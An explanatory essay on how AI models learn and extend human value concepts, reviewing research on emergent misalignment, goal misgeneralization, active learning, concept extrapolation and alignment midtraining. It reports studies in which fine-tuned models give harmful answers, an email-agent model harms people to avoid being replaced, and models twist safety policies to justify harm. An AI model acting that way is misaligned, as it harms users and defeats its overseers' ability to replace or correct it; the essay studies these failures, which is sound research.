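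Models could also converge because of what they have in common. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, whose settings are random, resemble each other even more than trained ones do, so some of the similarity comes from their shared design. Most models also learn from photographs and text that people made. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence by itself doesn't show that models are approaching a single underlying reality.

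This weakens the evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, which is about the world rather than the internet. It matters less to a company that wants a model to understand "harmful" as people do, since learning from human writing is a good way to do that. But these experiments compare ordinary images and captions, so they don't test whether models converge on the words people argue about.

### Emergent misalignment

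Some of the most suggestive evidence about value concepts was found by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe how Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers have since produced this "emergent misalignment" by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips.

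The effect is hard to explain if a model stores bad code, bad medicine and cruelty as unrelated facts. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes one explanation, in which a model learns many characters from human writing and later training selects one of them to be the assistant. An assistant that slips security holes into code is probably malicious, so training on such code favours a malicious character, who behaves badly elsewhere too. This explanation requires that the model has already learned that different kinds of bad behaviour tend to occur together.

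In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside four models. Harmful training strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in the opposite direction made misaligned models behave almost normally again. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

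Li and colleagues think the effect is narrower than this suggests. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer of each model. It still shows that the harm spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that they could use a model's internal activity before the training to predict which questions it would affect.

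Format mattered as well. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also extracted the internal direction that separates misaligned from normal behaviour in each model and compared the directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated:

| Training data compared | Similarity of directions |
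|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

If there were a single good–bad direction, it should have appeared in all three rows. Removing the direction for insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice even made the model worse.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another explanation, from Wyse and colleagues, that the training makes models more obedient and more likely to see hostile intent in a prompt. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the models also got worse at playing characters consistently, so part of the effect may be damage rather than a switch to a villain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost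 at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

Models therefore probably have several broad, overlapping representations of bad behaviour instead of a single scale from good to bad. Nearly everyone would call most of the training examples bad, so they are better evidence about clear cases of "harmful" than about the cases that divide labellers.

Unlike the others, one dataset expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and models trained on it also gave misaligned answers. In one of Li and colleagues' models, the direction from this training had a similarity of 0.80 to the one for bad medical advice. The two datasets share a conversational format, which may explain much of the resemblance. But if the resemblance comes from their content, the model has grouped odd tastes with harmful advice, and few people would call odd tastes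 harmful, even if they disagree about what else is.

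## New situations that familiar examples do not settle

Almost everyone would agree that insecure code and dangerous medical advice are bad, but people who agree on such examples can still disagree about a case unlike any of them. The examples may fit several rules, and people may not notice how the rules differ until they face a case where the rules conflict.

The online post *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives the example of deciding who counts as a pilot at a paragliding event. Suppose people label 1,000 visitors, half with both a licence and flying experience and half with neither. They all agree that the first half are pilots and the second half are not. One labeller may be going by the licence and another by experience, but they won't disagree until someone arrives who got a licence yesterday and has never flown alone.

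In learning theory, the version space is the set of all rules that fit every labelled example. Its region of disagreement is the set of items on which at least two of those rules give different answers. With only these two features, four rules fit the 1,000 labels:

| Rule | Both | Neither | Licence only | Experience only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a licence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Has experience | Yes | No | No | Yes |
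| Has both | Yes | No | No | No |
| Has at least one | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The four rules disagree only in the last two columns, which are the region of disagreement. Kappa between the labellers is 1, and a model that learned any of the four rules would score 100% on a test with visitors of the familiar kinds. Another million labels of those kinds would not eliminate any of the rules, but one label in each of the last two columns would eliminate all but one.

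Fitting many familiar examples is good evidence that a rule works for familiar cases. A rule that is wrong about 1% of those cases has only a 0.004% chance of fitting 1,000 random examples. But if one visitor in 10,000 has a licence and no experience, there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 examples include no such person.

Learners favour some rules over others, so although some odd rule will always fit any set of examples, this argument does not imply that models usually learn the wrong one. A reply in the comments on that post gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which could in principle have learned some other distinction but in practice usually learns the intended one. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, people and models often favour the same rules. The pilots are a harder case because "has a licence" and "has experience" are both natural rules.

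### The disagreement coefficient

In active learning, the program chooses which items people should label. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a basic method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. The program goes through unlabelled items one at a time and requests a label only if the rules that fit all earlier labels give different answers for the new item. Suppose "tall" had a sharp cut-off at the median height. Once people had labelled a 178 cm man as not tall and a 181 cm man as tall, the program would request labels only for men between those heights. On average, it would request about 14 labels for the first 1,000 men.

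How well this works depends on the disagreement coefficient. Take the correct rule and every other rule that differs from it on at most a share r of items. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r, of

(share of items in these rules' region of disagreement) / r

For "tall", a nearly correct cut-off can be slightly too high or slightly too low, so the region of disagreement covers 2r of the men and the coefficient is 2. For "medium height", the coefficient is 4 because there are two edges and each can move both ways. But if only 1% of men counted as medium, the coefficient would be 100. A rule that picked out a tiny range elsewhere would be wrong about little more than 1% of men, so nearly correct rules could disagree about everyone.

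*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes the worst case, in which the coefficient is n. There are n items and n wrong rules, and each rule makes its single mistake on a different item, so the program has to check all n items to eliminate the wrong rules.

A low coefficient does not protect against unfamiliar cases, because it weights items by how common they are in the population the program learns from. If that population contains no licensed beginners, they add nothing to the coefficient. According to Hanneke, the coefficient changes by at most a factor of four if no group of items becomes more than twice or less than half as common. There is no such limit if a new kind of item appears.

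### Tanks and sunny days

The coefficient measures disagreement between candidate rules, not between people. An old machine-learning fable, retold on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates the difference. A network seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden in a forest, but it had only learned to recognize bright pictures, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without were taken on cloudy days. The two rules give different answers for a tank on a cloudy day, though people would agree that it is a tank.

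| | Candidate rules agree | Candidate rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | A man of 200 cm is tall | A tank on a cloudy day is a tank |
| **People disagree** | A man of 180 cm is tall | A licensed beginner is a pilot |

In the bottom left, the learner has seen so many labels that every curve that still fits them predicts an even split at 180 cm. People disagree about the man, but the examples leave little doubt about how their answers will split.

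Arbital uses the term "inductive ambiguity" for cases where more than one fairly simple concept fits the data. A person who looked at the tank photographs might ask which concept the labeller meant, and the hope is that an AI could do the same. To do so, the AI has to look for a second concept, perhaps by blocking the first one and learning again from the same examples. Asking about borderline cases of the first concept is not enough. A program that had settled on brightness might show people random patterns of medium brightness. They would answer "not a tank", and the program would conclude that tanks require very bright pictures.

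The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects in a comment that the hard part may be motivating an AI to ask about an ambiguity, rather than getting it to notice one. He argues that a moderately sophisticated AI could predict what people would say about each classification. His point looks stronger now that language models can predict well how people use the word "tank".

### Galileo and the Pope

People can also hold different theories without their answers showing it. In 1633 the Inquisition convicted Galileo of heresy for believing that the Earth moves around the Sun. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, point out that he and Pope Urban VIII would have agreed on most astronomical predictions. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models gave very similar positions for the planets. If both men had labelled a thousand dates as "eclipse" or "no eclipse", they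 would have seemed to share a theory.

Oktar and colleagues call a difference in judgments "divergence" and a difference in the underlying representations "misalignment." Kappa and alpha measure only divergence. To measure misalignment, researchers can ask people how similar pairs of items are and compare the patterns in their answers, much as Marti and colleagues did with finches and whales.

More data doesn't necessarily expose misalignment. The stars look the same size all year. This fitted both the Pope's theory, because the Earth stays at the centre, and Galileo's, because the stars are so far away. Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, which ruled out the traditional system with the Earth at the centre. But the phases also fit Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth.

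Galileo and Urban could state their theories, so they knew that they disagreed, but labellers who have never come across a licensed beginner may not know which rule they are using.

### Where the measures part

In the Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander applies a similar idea to values. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so "strong" is a useful word, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Which countries rank as happiest also depends on the measure. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

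Suppose two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. If one person is a standard deviation above average on the first measure and another is a standard deviation below, the first person also scores higher on the second measure 99.8% of the time. If they are 3 and 2.9 standard deviations above average, the figure is only 56%. Two people 0.1 standard deviations apart near the average would be just as hard to rank, but anyone looking for the best candidate will end up comparing people at the top.

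Alexander imagines a child who learns "happy" from a millionaire with a loving family and "unhappy" from a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples don't determine whether "happy" refers to emotion or to satisfaction with life. Two people could learn different concepts this way, agree on 99.9% of questions, and never discover that their concepts differ.

He thinks morality works the same way. Under most moral systems, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but the systems differ greatly on what someone with unlimited power should do. With that power, a utilitarian might want to fill the universe with nervous tissue in a state of euphoria, which a religious person would find abominable.

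That example made Alexander doubt his own metaphor, because people with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, while an outcome that is ideal under one moral system can be horrifying under another. Instead, he compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map.

Some of Alexander's readers suggested principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single score that captures the most variation. It can summarize several measures of happiness, but, as one reader replied, it can't determine whether emotion or life satisfaction matters more. Alexander also limits his argument to people who think morality depends on our own conception of it. If there are moral facts independent of that conception, extreme cases have right answers, but labels on ordinary cases might still not be enough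 for a model to find them.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments from 2021 and 2022 showed that models can competently follow the wrong rule in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game that rewarded them only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

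Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made this much less common. But one counterexample doesn't eliminate a rule in real training, as it does in the version space. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The mouse kept relying on the location until the researchers let the cheese appear across quite a large area around that corner.

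In a third test, the agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. This test resembles the pilot example more than the coin example, because a person who had seen only the training mazes could reasonably choose either one.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar problem in a language model. They gave it ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the model asks the user for each value before answering. It also handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked the user what 6 was, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. Every example had included a question to the user, so they were all consistent with the rule "always ask at least one question".

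*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that every case it found came from a demonstration, not from a system in use. The cases also show only how the agents behaved, which doesn't prove that they had a wrong internal goal. The coin case is still a clear counterexample to the idea that models fail where people disagree, because the agent failed even though anyone who knew what the game rewarded would have gone for the coin.

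### Extending a concept on purpose

Some researchers want AI systems to notice when a concept no longer clearly applies and to extend it sensibly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a set of photographs in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". An AI that can change the text might produce unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Armstrong wants it to recognize that expression and text no longer match, then generate several possible meanings of the labels.

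The number of candidates could be enormous. Armstrong's simplest example is a picture of one handwritten digit above another, where both are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to sort the pictures. He proposes using unlabelled pictures. If many of them have a 0 above a 1, they show that the top and bottom digits can differ, and the AI needs labels only for features that don't always match in these pictures.

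Once the AI has several candidates, it could choose an option that does fairly well on all of them. Armstrong suggests adding up the logarithms of their scores, as a placeholder for a better method. Suppose one option scores 100 by the first candidate and 1 by the second, while another scores 40 by both. The base-10 logarithms add up to 2 for the first option and about 3.2 for the second, so the AI would choose the second.

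The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that two extrapolations can be exact opposites. Someone who wants a high bank balance today might want it high forever, or high only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Both extrapolations fit everything the person has done so far, but once the blockchain reaches that length, no balance satisfies both. Armstrong replies that an AI should ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them. That answers the bank balance example, but he accepts that compromise doesn't work between values that are truly opposed, as Alexander's moral systems might be.

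Unlabelled data also have a limit. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagines an AI that has seen millions of good and bad burritos and then makes one with a tiny self-replicating robot inside. The new burrito resembles the good ones in every respect that varied among the examples, but none of the examples contained such a robot, because people can't make one. The post's author replies that an AI would do better if it could also observe what happens to people who eat burritos.

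### Do new cases depend on values?

The AI safety researcher Robert Miles gives a reason to think that no set of factual labels could be enough to teach a model a human concept. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, he considers a plan for training an AI to answer factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, so that people can judge its proposals by their own values. But a proposal may lead to a situation so strange that people would have to revise their concepts. How they revise them depends on what they care about, which the AI would not learn from training questions that are deliberately limited to facts.

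The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, which explores the same problem, includes an example in which a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work perfectly, but it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. An owner who knew nothing of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy after the operation. Yet turning a diamond into its mirror image does no harm, and neither does moving or rotating the dog. It seems the AI has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to know which changes matter.

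Several commenters reply that the AI doesn't need to extend the concept to every case. It could answer "ambiguous" and recommend only plans that leave the diamond unambiguously safe. It could also refuse to judge a pilot who has a licence but no experience, since no such person appeared in training. The counter-reply is that every new case differs from the examples in some way, so the AI needs to know which differences matter.

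The post considers an AI that repeatedly adds its own safe answers to its training data, extending the concept a little further each time. It calls this implausible but has no proof that it is impossible. One difficulty is that mistakes accumulate. If each new answer were 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that 100 in a row were all right would be about 37%.

Miles's argument is strongest for an AI that learns people's concepts only from answers to factual questions. A language model is also trained on much text about why people keep dogs, and could infer that a dog that can't eat is in trouble. The argument still applies where people's values differ, because then there may be several ways to extend the concept to new situations.

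### Recent tests with language models

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a small language model learned from the same examples but generalized from them differently. The examples were conversations that expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

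Li, Wichers and colleagues then used the method on a safety problem. In their test, a model acted as a company's email agent, found out that the company might replace it, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The training examples were ordinary short conversations. Reading about the reasons for good behaviour before training on these examples cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the earlier reading, training on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

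Giving reasons for rules also seemed to help models interpret them. One model that learned five rules without explanations twisted its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that a similar approach worked in a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, including in unfamiliar situations.

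OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. One copy of a model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on as many about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first copy did best on questions that resembled the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

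The two results are compatible. OpenAI's documents were mainly stories and articles about what AI systems did, and no examples of good behaviour followed them. In the study by Li, Wichers and colleagues, documents and examples worked much better together than either did alone. Perhaps explanations help a model choose between rules that fit its examples, but can't replace the examples.

Current models also respond differently to difficult requests, even though their training on clear ones is much the same. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave their 300,000 conflicts between values to twelve models from four companies. In over 70,000 cases, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Yet all twelve were more likely than usual to refuse requests that involved a risk of child grooming. The companies train their models differently, so gaps in the written principles probably explain only part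 of the disagreement.

### Hypothetical cases as a warning

If people agree about familiar cases and then split over a hypothetical one, they may have been using different rules all along. Suppose half of people go by whether someone has a licence and half go by experience. A panel of five would be unanimous about a licensed beginner only 6% of the time, so asking about that one case would probably reveal a difference that 1,000 labels of familiar cases had not.

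A split could also mean that the hypothetical is a borderline case. Asking about a veteran without a licence can help show whether people are unsure or are using different criteria. People who go by the licence will accept the licensed beginner and reject the veteran, while people who go by experience will do the opposite. If people were just unsure, their answers to the two questions should show no such pattern.

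A unanimous panel is much less informative than a split one. If 95% of people go by experience, a panel of five will be unanimous 77% of the time, and a model trained on the 1,000 labels may still have learned to go by the licence. People agreed about the coin and would agree about the tank, yet in both cases the model used a rule that nobody had in mind. Such mistakes are fairly easy to fix once found, because people can supply reliable labels for the new case.

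Situations that reveal a wrong rule are hard to find. Researchers could train several models on the same examples, search for cases on which the models disagree, and show those cases to people. But the models may all learn the same wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues' agents made the same mistakes when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, so comparing the agents would not have revealed the problem.

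If people and models lack the same knowledge, neither will notice the problem. A panel of owners who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would all call the dog healthy, and so would any model trained on their labels. Asking more people whether the dog was healthy would not help. Someone would have to ask whether it could eat, or give it food and watch.
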